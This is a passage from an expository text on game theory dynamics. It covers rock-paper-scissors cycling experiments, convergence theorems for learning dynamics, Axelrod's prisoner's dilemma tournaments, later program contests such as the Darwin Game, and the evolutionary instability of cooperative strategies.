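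Smaller steps reduce this effect. Adding a constant K to every payoff shortens the steps by making the payoffs more alike, although it doesn't change the replicator equation. The equilibrium attracts nearby populations if K(a − 2) is greater than 1. With a = 4, K must exceed 0.5, and with a = 2 no constant is large enough. A population that updates in rounds may therefore keep cycling in a game where the continuous model predicts that it will settle.

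### Averages over time

The equilibrium can still be a good forecast of the average shares. When a population circles continuously at a = 2, each share returns to its starting value after every lap, so its growth rate averages zero over the lap. Each strategy's average payoff therefore equals the population's. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, this is possible only if the shares average one third each.

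At any given moment one action is usually better than the others, so someone who saw only those averages might wrongly conclude that the population was at equilibrium. In the example above, paper earns 1.3 when the average is 1.

When a is below 2, the averages don't settle either. Each phase lasts so much longer than the one before that the current phase always has a large effect on the average. Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Josef Hofbauer found in 1995 that the average ends up moving round a triangle, which they named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. A population whose members gradually move towards the best reply follows the same triangle.

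### Cycles among students

Human play is much less regular than these equations predict. Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013), in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, had 72 students play the game with a = 2 in twelve groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, a computer paired the members of each group at random, and students saw only their own choice, their opponent's choice and their own payoff.

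A group of six has 28 possible mixes of strategies, and the groups jumped between them erratically. To look for an overall direction in these jumps, the researchers drew a line from the point of equal shares to the edge of the triangle of possible mixes. They counted how often each group crossed the line in the direction that theory predicts and subtracted the crossings the other way.

The groups completed an average of 8.5 net laps, or about one every 35 rounds. Nine went forwards overall and three went backwards, with totals between −5 and 25. The cycling did not fade in the second half, but it was so slow that the average was not clearly different from zero until about round 150. A shorter experiment could easily have missed it. Students played rock 36% of the time and paper and scissors 32% each, which is close to equilibrium.

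Xu and colleagues could match the rate of cycling with a model in which players make noisy best replies to the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the previous round. But the students never saw those shares. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) proposed a rule that uses only what the students saw. Each player repeats the last action or switches to one of the other two, with fixed probabilities that depend on whether the player just won, tied or lost.

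Students who won usually repeated their action. When a was at least 2, students who lost were most likely to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent's, so someone whose rock had lost to paper tended to play scissors next. These habits are enough to produce cycles. If rock is common, paper players mostly win and stay with paper, while scissors players mostly lose to rock and move to paper.

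Wang and colleagues compared five values of a, with twelve groups of six students at each value. They left out one group at a = 1.1 whose members rarely changed their action. The last two columns below give the rates they calculated from the students' observed habits. One calculation uses responses to wins, ties and losses, and the other uses only how often students moved from each action to another.

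| a | Replicator equation | Laps per round | From responses to results | From own last action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Spirals out | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Circles | 0.027 | 0.026 | −0.001 |
| 4 | Spirals in | 0.031 | 0.030 | −0.002 |
| 9 | Spirals in | 0.022 | 0.018 | −0.008 |
| 100 | Spirals in | 0.018 | 0.017 | −0.008 |

Groups cycled at every value of a, including those where the replicator equation predicts that cycles die out. The rate was lower at a = 9 and a = 100, but not significantly. The response rule fits very well, but its probabilities come from the same groups whose cycling it explains, so this isn't a test on new data. The group-by-group results for a = 2 also nearly match those from 2013. They seem to come from the same twelve groups, counted more finely. If so, the two papers are not independent evidence for that case.

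Responding to results can even give players higher payoffs than randomising. When a is above 2, everyone benefits from fewer ties, and a group can reduce ties if its members all use a suitable rule. The best of 2.4 billion rules that Wang and colleagues sampled would give a payoff about 10% above equilibrium when a is large, though the average rule did slightly worse than equilibrium. One of the best rules produced hardly any cycling. However, an opponent who worked out the group's shared rule might be able to exploit it.

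### Continuous time and rounds

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, gave students far more information. Each student played against the average of the seven others in the session, and a coloured map showed what every possible mixture would currently earn. In some three-minute periods, students could change their strategy at any moment. The change took effect either instantly or gradually, in which case moving from one pure action to another took ten seconds. Other periods had 20 rounds of nine seconds each, and everyone's choices took effect at the same time.

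There were two main payoff matrices. In the stable one, a win paid 60, 60 or 30 more than a tie, depending on the action, and a loss paid 12, 12 or 6 less. In the unstable one, the sizes of the gains and losses were swapped. If players move gradually towards the best reply, the population settles when the product of the three gains exceeds the product of the three losses. With the simpler payoffs above, the gains are a − 1 and the losses are 1, so the threshold is again a = 2. Both matrices have the same equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors, with a payoff of 48.

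In continuous time, the students' cycles were obvious. They were wider with the unstable matrix, as predicted, and they changed direction when the experimenters reversed the order in which the actions beat one another. But the cycles also persisted with the stable matrix, where in theory they should die out. They shrank over successive periods, then levelled off at a distance of about 0.1 from the equilibrium shares.

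With the stable matrix, the averages were close to equilibrium. With the unstable one, best-reply theory predicts a triangular cycle with average shares of 24%, 31% and 45% and an average payoff of 51.1. Observed shares were closer to these than to the Nash equilibrium in four of the five unstable treatments, and payoffs were between 48.8 and 50.7. This is stronger evidence for the triangle than the same economists had in *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009). *Testing the TASP* used a game with a fourth strategy and found no cycles. Even in its most favourable condition, the average was only slightly closer to the triangle's than to the Nash equilibrium.

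Cason and colleagues reported that the treatments played in rounds "exhibit weak or no cycles", which matched previous studies. In *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013) found two errors in the program that counted crossings. The program sometimes miscalculated where a move crossed the line, and it left out moves that began or ended on the line. The table gives their corrected index, which is 1 if every crossing is in the predicted direction and 0 if equal numbers go each way.

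| | Stable matrix | Unstable matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous time, gradual changes | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Continuous time, instant changes | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Rounds, mixtures allowed | 0.38 (not significant) | 0.79 |
| Rounds, pure actions only | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.79 |

The corrections left the original conclusion about the stable matrix unchanged. Wang, Zhu and Xu then counted laps around points other than the Nash equilibrium. For each of the two non-significant cases, they found a point at which the index was significant (0.41 with mixtures and 0.14 with pure actions), and they concluded that every treatment had cycles. But searching many points is likely to produce some significant results by chance, and an index of 0.14 means that crossings in the two directions were nearly balanced, so "weak" still seems a fair description.

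Slow cycles would also have been hard to detect in the experiment. At the rate Xu and colleagues measured, a population would complete only about 0.6 of a cycle in a 20-round period. Each of the two disputed treatments had 600 rounds in total, compared with 3,600 in the twelve groups of six.

### Rules that ignore other players' payoffs

Play often fails to converge in games other than rock–paper–scissors, too. From the 1950s, many theorists hoped to justify Nash equilibrium by a process called fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's average past behaviour. In 1964, Shapley found a two-player game in which fictitious play does not reach the only equilibrium.

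One version of Shapley's game is rock–paper–scissors in which a win pays 1 and a tie or a loss pays nothing. If one player's rock is beating the other's scissors, the loser eventually switches to paper. The first player then eventually switches to scissors, and so on through the six outcomes in which somebody wins. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) explains that the time spent at each outcome grows geometrically, so the averages over time don't converge either. If a process like this instead keeps cycling among only four outcomes, as when a penalty kicker and a goalkeeper each choose between two sides, the averages do approach an equilibrium.

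Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that the difficulty extends beyond fictitious play. They call a dynamic uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on their own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Best-replying and the replicator equation are both uncoupled. They proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled dynamic without memory converges to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. They assume that a convergent dynamic would correct small deviations at a definite rate.

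One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan devised, with three players who each have two actions. Player 1 wants to choose a different action from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, every player plays each action half the time.

Suppose that players 2 and 3 are playing their equilibrium strategies, but player 1 is playing one action 51% of the time. Slightly changing only player 3's payoffs gives a game where this is the equilibrium. A dynamic that converges in that game must leave player 1 at 51%. But player 1's adjustment can't depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at 51% in the original game. The same argument applies to the other players. So no player directly corrects their own deviation, which implies that some small deviations from equilibrium will grow.

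Despite this result, uncoupled dynamics can converge in particular families of games, such as two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. They can also stay near equilibrium most of the time if occasional departures are allowed. And they can reach a correlated equilibrium, in which each player gets a recommended action based on a shared signal and nobody gains by ignoring it.

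Randomness and memory also help play converge. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006), players may choose at random and remember recent rounds. The shortest memory that guarantees convergence in every game with a pure equilibrium is two rounds. With the rule that achieves this, each player repeats their action if nobody changed action between the last two rounds and their own was a best reply. Otherwise, they choose at random. Once the group happens to play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes action again.

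This is a blind search, so it can take a very long time. If ten players each choose at random among three actions, they hit a particular combination once in 59,049 attempts on average. Rock–paper–scissors has no pure equilibrium to find. For such games, Hart and Mas-Colell give a rule with a longer memory, under which players keep cycling through a fixed sequence of actions, though the frequencies of those actions are close to an equilibrium.

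### Games in which no dynamic converges to exactly the equilibria

An obstacle remains even if players can also take each other's payoffs into account. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every continuous, deterministic dynamic without memory, whether or not it is uncoupled.

They define convergence in terms of chain recurrence. A mix of strategies is chain recurrent if players who start there can return to it by following the dynamic with occasional nudges, no matter how small the nudges have to be. By the theorem, some games have no dynamic whose chain recurrent mixes are exactly the Nash equilibria.

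The example is a two-player game with three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop. A dynamic that met the definition would have to shrink the space of all possible mixes onto that loop without tearing the space. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space doesn't, much as a drumskin can't be pulled onto its rim without tearing.

The paper's abstract says that in such games, any dynamic has starting points that never lead to equilibrium, but *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) makes clear that this is too strong. Every game has a dynamic that reaches some equilibrium from every starting point. It moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium and stops at any other equilibrium on the way. In the loop game, this dynamic fails the 2022 definition because small nudges can carry the players along the loop to the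 far side, and they then cross the middle again. Some mixes in the middle are therefore chain recurrent without being equilibria.

The example is also unusual, since almost all games have only isolated equilibria. Milionis and colleagues showed that in those games, moving straight to a chosen equilibrium does satisfy their definition. But they also proved a version of the theorem for approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. This version holds when that amount is at most about 0.09, with payoffs between 0 and 1, and it still holds if all the payoffs in the example change slightly. Like the original theorem, it only rules out matching the whole set of approximate equilibria exactly, so a dynamic could still always reach one of them.

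### The cost of knowing where to go

Moving straight to an equilibrium is a poor model of learning, because players would have to know the equilibrium in advance. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether there is a convergent dynamic whose next step a computer can quickly work out from any mix. Finding an equilibrium is believed to be hard. It is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, and most computer scientists doubt that every problem in that class has a fast algorithm (that is, that P = PPAD).

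Suppose a fast program could give the direction of the straight-line dynamic in any game. The chosen equilibrium must lie on that line, and Biggar and colleagues prove that one can quickly find any equilibrium on a given line. The program would therefore give a fast way to find equilibria, and P would equal PPAD.

They also consider any convergent dynamic with a measure of progress, a quantity that changes in one direction at every step until the players reach equilibrium. If both the steps and the measure were easy to compute in every game, PPAD would equal a smaller class called CLS, which experts also think is unlikely.

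It is still unknown whether an easily computed dynamic could converge in every game without such a measure. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that none could unless P = PPAD. This is hard to prove because each step might be easy to compute but the number of steps astronomical, so the dynamic would not be a fast way to find equilibria. They also show that a common proof method, which treats the dynamic as a black box and uses only its next step from various points, is unlikely to work.

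### Predicting the cycle instead

Biggar and Papadimitriou study which cycles last. They represent a game as a network of its pure outcomes, with an arrow from one outcome to another if one player can gain by making that change alone. They prove that a repeating path through this network is stable under best-reply dynamics if and only if it is stable under the replicator equation. A computer can quickly check whether a given path is stable. A cycle of more than four outcomes with no arrows leading out of it is stable whatever the exact payoffs. The six-outcome cycles in Shapley's and Jordan's games are of this kind.

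The test applies to a path someone has already picked out. It isn't a fast way to search for stable paths, and it doesn't cover chaotic behaviour, in which play never repeats.

Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, make a more general forecast by finding sets of outcomes that players can move around within but never leave, then estimating the probability of ending up in each set from a given starting point. In Shapley's game, this method identifies the six-outcome cycle. It doesn't help in ordinary rock–paper–scissors, where the only such set contains all nine outcomes. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, show that under the replicator equation every mix in that game is chain recurrent, so tiny nudges could eventually take the players from any mix to any other.

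Their result is for two separate populations, such as row players and column players. Having two populations changes the outcome, as it does in Hawk–Dove. Equal shares no longer attract nearby mixes, even when a is above 2.

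## Axelrod's tournaments and later contests between submitted programs

The earlier comparison of conditional cooperation with constant defection left out almost every strategy possible in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Even a five-round match allows more than two billion deterministic rules for responding to the opponent's previous moves. Nobody can compare them all, so in 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts on the game to submit computer programs and played them against one another.

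Axelrod received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and added a program that cooperated or defected at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. The payoffs were the usual 5 points for defecting alone, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points, so the number of opponents a program outscored did not matter.

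The simplest entry, tit for tat, came first. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it, and it averaged 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that unbroken cooperation would have earned. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that never defect first, or at least not until the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the other programs averaged 401.

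Axelrod published an analysis and held a second tournament, which drew 62 entries from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists. This time players didn't know how long a match would last. Everyone knew tit for tat had won the first tournament, and anyone could submit it, but only Rapoport did, and it won again.

### Losing every match and winning the tournament

Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent. Suppose it plays five rounds against a "prober", which also plays tit for tat but always defects in round 3.

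| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Cooperates, 3 | Cooperates, 3 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, 5 | Cooperates, 0 | 11 |
| Prober | Cooperates, 3 | Cooperates, 3 | Defects, 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, 5 | 16 |

Tit for tat defects once for each of its opponent's defections, one round later, so the only defection it can't return is one in the final round. It finishes exactly 5 points behind an opponent that defects in that round, and level with any other. In one match of Axelrod's first tournament, it played Joss, a program that followed tit for tat but defected 10% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. Two of these defections set off retaliation in every round from the 25th onwards, and Joss won with a very low score of 241 to tit for tat's 236.

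Now add a program that always defects, and let each of the three also play a copy of itself.

| | Against tit for tat | Against prober | Against constant defector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat earns | 15 | 11 | 4 | 30 |
| Prober earns | 16 | 9 | 4 | 29 |
| Constant defector earns | 9 | 9 | 5 | 23 |

Tit for tat loses to both of the other programs but still wins the tournament, because it scores so well against its own copy. Without the matches between copies, it would come last, with 15 points to the prober's 20 and the defector's 18. In Axelrod's tournaments, which had 15 and 63 programs, a single match mattered much less, but other details of the field mattered a great deal.

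In the first one, the nice programs all scored about 600 against each other, so their order depended on the programs that weren't nice. The most important of these was Downing, which estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and defection and then chose whatever would pay best. It started from the assumption that opponents were unresponsive, so it defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat's replies led it to estimate that cooperation paid, and tit for tat scored 597 against it. In the table of scores that Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reprint, six of the other seven nice programs got between 158 and 309 against Downing. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.)

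Axelrod concluded that tit for tat succeeded by being nice, retaliating at once, forgiving after one round and being easy to recognise. But the right amount of forgiveness depended on the opponents. Axelrod found that "tit for two tats", which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th. One of its opponents was Tester, which defected at the start and, if the other player didn't retaliate, later defected in alternate rounds. Tit for two tats never punished Tester because Tester never defected twice in a row.

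### Letting successful programs multiply

Axelrod also used the scores from the second tournament to simulate a series of future tournaments. The simulation updated each program's share of the population in rounds, as in rock–paper–scissors, using its average score against the current mix as its payoff. Axelrod called the simulation "ecological" because it changed the shares of existing programs without adding new ones by mutation.

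In the three-program example, if the programs start out equally common, the constant defectors fall from 33% to 28% in one generation and eventually disappear. The population settles at two thirds tit for tat and one third probers. Probers do better than tit for tat when they are rare, because a prober earns 16 against tit for tat, while tit for tat earns 15 against itself. But probers do badly against each other.

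Among Axelrod's 63 programs, those that had ranked in the bottom third were almost gone after 50 generations. The program Harrington, the only one in the top 15 that wasn't nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As these died out, it did too. After 1,000 generations, tit for tat was the most common program and was growing fastest.

Tit for tat was not on its way to taking over, however. The game theorist Ken Binmore's review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation* describes how Bruce Linster repeated the simulation and found that the population settled into a mixture, with tit for tat making up a little more than a sixth. This is to be expected, because nice programs earn 3 a round against each other, so once only nice programs are left, they all score the same and their shares stop changing. The final shares depend on how well each program did against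 opponents that have since died out.

The results also depend on the starting mix. Axelrod tried six variations, and tit for tat came first in five. But when Linster explored the possible starting mixes systematically, tit for tat finished as the most common program only about a quarter of the time. Linster also ran the simulation with a different field of all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can play. From a wide range of starting points, more than half of the population ended up playing "cooperate until betrayed", which never forgives, so forgiveness isn't necessary for success.

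### Other formats and larger fields

Rapoport and colleagues kept the scores from the first tournament but changed the format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, and the winner of each group went into a final. Tit for tat reached the final in 42% of these tournaments, more than any other program, but won only 11%. A program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%, and another nice program won 25%.

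The scores suggest that both of these programs defected in the last two rounds, which gave them 600 points to tit for tat's 595. Most of the finalists were nice, so a few points often decided the winner. Coming first therefore means little when the leading programs are so close, and the result isn't evidence that tit for tat plays badly.

Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won, which puts tit for tat last. This objection is weaker, because a program that always defects can never lose a match, and if payoffs measure what the players want, the players have no reason to care about beating each opponent. The researchers' point about payoffs is more serious. If defecting alone scored 200, cooperating alone scored −200 and mutual cooperation scored only 1, a single defection in the last round would outweigh a whole match of cooperation. They suspect that tit for tat would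 not win a tournament with payoffs like these, though they didn't run one.

Some of the programs in Axelrod's tournaments used random numbers, so luck affected the result too. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code for the 63 programs working again and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program mostly played tit for tat, but it could break out of cycles of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checked whether its opponent seemed to be random or was defecting too often. Tit for tat also came first overall when Knight and colleagues left out matches between a program and a copy of itself.

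The program that had originally come second dropped to 12th. Knight and colleagues corrected a bug in its code that could carry a count over from one match to the next. They don't know whether the bug affected the original result.

They also tested the effect of new entrants, using 209 strategies from the Axelrod library, a collection of open-source programs for the game. They added every combination of one to four strategies. Tit for tat won between 61% and 85% of these tournaments, depending on how many strategies they added. It was hard to beat as long as most of the field came from the original tournament, where programs cooperated 75% of the time on average. Many of the original entrants had expected to face tit for tat and designed their programs to cooperate with it.

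When Knight and colleagues entered all 272 programs together, Borufsen's did best of the originals, finishing 16th. They also ran the original 63 alone, with a 1% chance that each move would be the opposite of the one the program chose. Cooperation fell to 65%, and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. After such an error, two tit-for-tat players can end up taking turns punishing each other.

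Most of the leaders among the 272 were computer-optimised programs. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes their training. The best is a table of 64 responses, one for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. In a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, optimised programs took the top 11 places, and tit for tat never won. The leaders didn't defect first, but they exploited weaker programs that did.

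Harper and colleagues had trained these programs against many of the same opponents, so their success is unsurprising. Repeating the tournament 50,000 times reduces the effect of luck but not this advantage. The programs also took seven of the top eight places when Knight and colleagues added Axelrod's entrants. This suggests that their skill carries over to other opponents to some extent, though three quarters of that field still came from the library.

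### When everyone knows the last round

Axelrod kept match lengths secret in the second tournament because players who know which round is last have no reason to fear retaliation in it. The lengths were still fixed in advance. As Binmore recounts, John Nachbar objected in 1992 that constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome of a game with a fixed length. This made little difference in practice because none of the 63 programs exploited the fixed lengths.

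In 2011, a reader of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, ran a tournament in which everyone knew that matches lasted 100 rounds. The 25 entries included several duplicates, leaving 21 distinct programs, and the organiser added one that played at random. In each round, a program scored 7 for defecting alone, 4 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone.

A player who expects its opponent to cooperate to the end gains 3 points by defecting in round 100. If both players will defect in round 100, neither loses anything by defecting in round 99, and the same reasoning then applies to round 98. The winner of the round-robin copied its opponent's moves for most of the match and defected in the last two rounds. The six programs that never defected first all finished outside the top five.

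The organiser then added 11 programs by readers of another blog and let the whole field reproduce according to score. After 600 generations, only three programs were left. Two defected from round 99 and together made up 81% of the population, and the third defected from round 98. If all three otherwise cooperate with each other, the match totals are as follows.

| | Against "defect from round 99" | Against "defect from round 98" |
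|---|---|---|
| "Defect from round 99" earns | 394 | 390 |
| "Defect from round 98" earns | 397 | 391 |

The choice of when to start defecting is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting from round 98 always scores higher, but everyone scores lower if everyone does it. The advantage is under 1% per generation, so the program that defected from round 98 spread slowly, rising from 19% of the population to 69% by generation 1,000. Defection could not shift to an even earlier round because no program that started before round 98 had survived.

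One entrant submitted a program designed to profit from recognising copies of itself. It opened with five defections as a signal, cooperated with opponents that did the same and defected against nearly all others. But each program started with only 90 copies in a population of 1,980, so this one rarely played against a copy of itself, and it was extinct by the sixth generation.

### Sharing five points

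The Darwin Game replaces the prisoner's dilemma with a contest over five points. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz played it in a college class and described it on LessWrong in 2017. Each turn, two programs each name a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each program scores the number it named; otherwise neither scores. Every program starts with 100 copies, and copies from the whole pool are paired at random for matches of about 100 turns. A program's share of all the points becomes its share of the next generation.

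The even split would be 2.5 each, so programs have to take turns claiming 3 and 2 to share the points equally. Two copies of the same program can't do this if it doesn't use random numbers. They make the same first claim and base each later claim on the same history, so their claims match every turn. The best they can do is claim 2 each, which wastes a point every turn. In Hawk–Dove, owners and intruders could avoid a fight because they had different roles, but nothing distinguishes the two copies.

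Random choices can create a difference. Suppose each copy claims 2 with probability p and 3 otherwise until their claims differ, and then they alternate. Two claims of 2 waste one point and two claims of 3 waste five, so before they start alternating they can expect to waste

(p² + 5(1 − p)²)/(2p(1 − p))

points between them. This is 3 points if they toss a fair coin. The minimum is about 2.24, when p is 0.69. That is under half a percent of the 500 points available in a 100-turn match, but small differences add up over hundreds of generations.

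*The Darwin Pregame* (Mowshowitz, 2017) sorts the entries into several types. Attackers keep claiming 3 to make the opponent settle for 2. Some cooperative programs fold, meaning they accept the 2. Others resist, either by holding the attacker below 2.5 a turn or by refusing to be outscored at all. Some programs are so badly designed that anyone can exploit them.

Early on, attacking can work because many programs fold. Folding can also make sense, since 2 points a turn is better than nothing and other opponents may eliminate the attacker. Later, success depends on gaining on the other survivors. Suppose only attackers and one cooperative type are left, and each type shares equally with its own kind.

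| Cooperative type's response to constant claims of 3 | Attacker earns per turn | Cooperative type earns per turn | Attackers take over if their share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims 2 | 3 | 2 | 0% |
| Claims 2 in 80% of turns and 3 in the rest | 2.4 | 1.6 | 10% |
| Always claims 3 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A program that gives in will lose to any attacker that lasts long enough. Resisting takes points from both sides, so it creates a tipping point, and the more firmly a program resists, the larger the share of attackers it can withstand. Here, unlike in Axelrod's tournaments, it can be worth giving up points to stop an opponent from earning more.

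### Recognising copies and reading code

In 2020, an organiser using the name lsusr ran *The Darwin Game* again with different rules. Copies of the same program automatically got 2.5 points each per turn when they met, so they no longer needed random numbers to share the points. Programs could also read the generation number and their opponents' source code, and players could form alliances.

The automatic split favours programs that are already common. Suppose two programs both earn 2.48 a turn against everyone else and 2.5 against their own copies. If one makes up half the population and the other a tenth, the first averages 2.490 and the second 2.482. The larger one grows faster although they play equally well, so an early lead was very valuable.

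Several players formed an alliance whose programs shared a block of code. Each program checked whether its opponent contained the same code and, if so, split the points perfectly. The programs became more hostile to outsiders over time, and from generation 90 each member's program could follow its own strategy. A player called Multicore joined the alliance but secretly submitted EarlyBirdMimicBot, a program that passed the check while running different instructions. It shared perfectly with the alliance's programs but also kept cooperating with outsiders. Multicore also got two other people to enter programs that would let EarlyBirdMimicBot take 3 points in most turns.

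MeasureBot, a program with a trap for opponents that tried to simulate it, led for the first 20 generations. EarlyBirdMimicBot overtook it during the next 20 and eventually eliminated every other program, as lsusr reported in the conclusion of *The Darwin Game*. The alliance's programs died out before generation 90, so its members' own strategies were never used.

EarlyBirdMimicBot probably owed its win more to these arrangements than to how it divided points with strangers. But a program could do well without reading code. The runner-up simply started with 2 and repeated its opponent's last claim whenever the two players' last claims had added up to 5. Otherwise, it chose at random between the higher of those claims and 5 minus that claim. The contest also had only one official run. Two earlier runs, which had bugs in the game software, went differently, and the alliance won one of them.

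### What a fixed field can show

No program can be the best against every opponent in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best first move is to defect against a program that always defects, but to cooperate with one that cooperates until its opponent defects. Unless a program can read its opponent's code, it can't tell which of these it faces before its first move, so it will score less than it could have against at least one of them. Which first move scores better overall depends on how common each opponent is.

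A tournament can measure this for a particular field. It can also disprove general claims, such as that complicated programs always do worse than simple ones. Once all the programs have played each other, anyone can recalculate the results with some of them removed or made more common, as Linster did, and as Knight and colleagues did. If the same program keeps winning, its success doesn't depend on the exact proportions of the field. But these calculations can't predict how it would do against a strategy nobody entered. The entrants in Axelrod's second tournament had all read the results of the first, so its 63 programs were a sample of what people would write after learning that tit for tat had won.

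## The repeated prisoner's dilemma when new strategies keep appearing

The 63 programs in Axelrod's second tournament never changed. If players occasionally alter their rules at random, strategies will appear that nobody would have thought to submit. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes how Axelrod tried this in 1987. Each of 20 players had 70 instructions, one for every history it could distinguish over the previous three rounds. Selection and mutation acted on these instructions for up to 150 generations. Rules resembling tit for tat became common, but cooperation sometimes collapsed into defection and then recovered.

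### Why no definite rule is safe

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed why such collapses are hard to prevent. When a pure strategy plays a copy of itself, the match always goes the same way, so most of its instructions are never used. A mutant that differs only in those instructions earns the same payoff, so selection can't remove it. If a third strategy then appears and triggers those instructions, the mutant may do better than the original.

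*Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) illustrates the argument with tit for tat, tit for two tats and "suspicious tit for tat", which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.75, the average payoffs per match are as follows.

| | Against tit for tat | Against tit for two tats | Against suspicious tit for tat |
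|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat earns | 12 | 12 | 8.6 |
| Tit for two tats earns | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Suspicious tit for tat earns | 11.4 | 14 | 4 |

When tit for tat meets its suspicious variant, the two take turns defecting for the whole match. Tit for two tats ignores the suspicious player's first defection, so both cooperate from the second round. If mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious players, tit for two tats gradually spreads at the expense of tit for tat. Once tit for two tats makes up more than two ninths of the population, the suspicious players earn more than 12 on average and spread too.

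Boyd and Lorberbaum proved that every pure strategy, including constant defection, is open to this kind of invasion if the continuation probability is high enough, which for these payoffs means above one third. Lorberbaum extended the result to randomising strategies in 1994.

The proof works only if some of a strategy's instructions are never used. If players sometimes make mistakes, every sequence of moves happens occasionally, so a mutant with different instructions no longer earns exactly the same as the original strategy. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) shows that a pure strategy can then be an ESS if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Constant defection qualifies, and so does a modified version of tit for tat. But when mistakes are rare, the mutant's disadvantage is tiny, and in a finite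 population it can still spread by chance.

### From defection to cooperation and back

Unconditional cooperation also ties with tit for tat until a defector appears.

| | Against unconditional cooperation | Against tit for tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation earns | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Tit for tat earns | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Constant defection earns | 20 | 8 | 4 |

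*Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) examines a finite population with these three strategies. The population cycles from defection to tit for tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and then back to defection. With the payoffs above, tit for tat can reach 20% of a population of defectors only by chance. Above that share, it earns more than defection and spreads. Unconditional cooperators then earn the same as everyone else, so their share drifts randomly. If it exceeds a third, a defector earns more than the 12 that everyone else earns, and defection returns.

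This undermines an earlier result. With only conditional cooperators and constant defectors, a population of ten Fermi imitators cooperated two thirds of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.9% of the time at β = 1. Allowing mutation to unconditional cooperation as well reduces these figures to about 45% and 20%. Stronger selection now reduces cooperation. It doesn't affect the drift from tit for tat to unconditional cooperation, but it makes the next step, to defection, almost certain and escape from defection harder.

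Longer games and larger populations can restore cooperation. With 100 players, β = 0.1 and a continuation probability of 0.9, the population spends about 80% of its time at tit for tat. Tit for tat needs to reach only 6% of the population to spread among defectors, while unconditional cooperators take much longer to drift to a majority. Imhof and colleagues found that the long-run average can be entirely tit for tat, even though constant defection is the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only one at which any switch would lower the player's payoff.

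A set of three strategies is still rather arbitrary. Even a player that remembers only its opponent's last move has eight possible deterministic rules, since it needs a first move and a response to each of the opponent's two moves. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) recommends that modellers choose an unbiased set of strategies that are equally demanding to compute. By that standard, any model that has tit for tat should also have suspicious tit for tat, and including it gives a population another way to escape defection. Suspicious players always defect against defectors and each other, so they can drift into a population of defectors. Once they exceed about 26% of the population, a newcomer that cooperates twice and then copies its opponent will earn more than the defectors.

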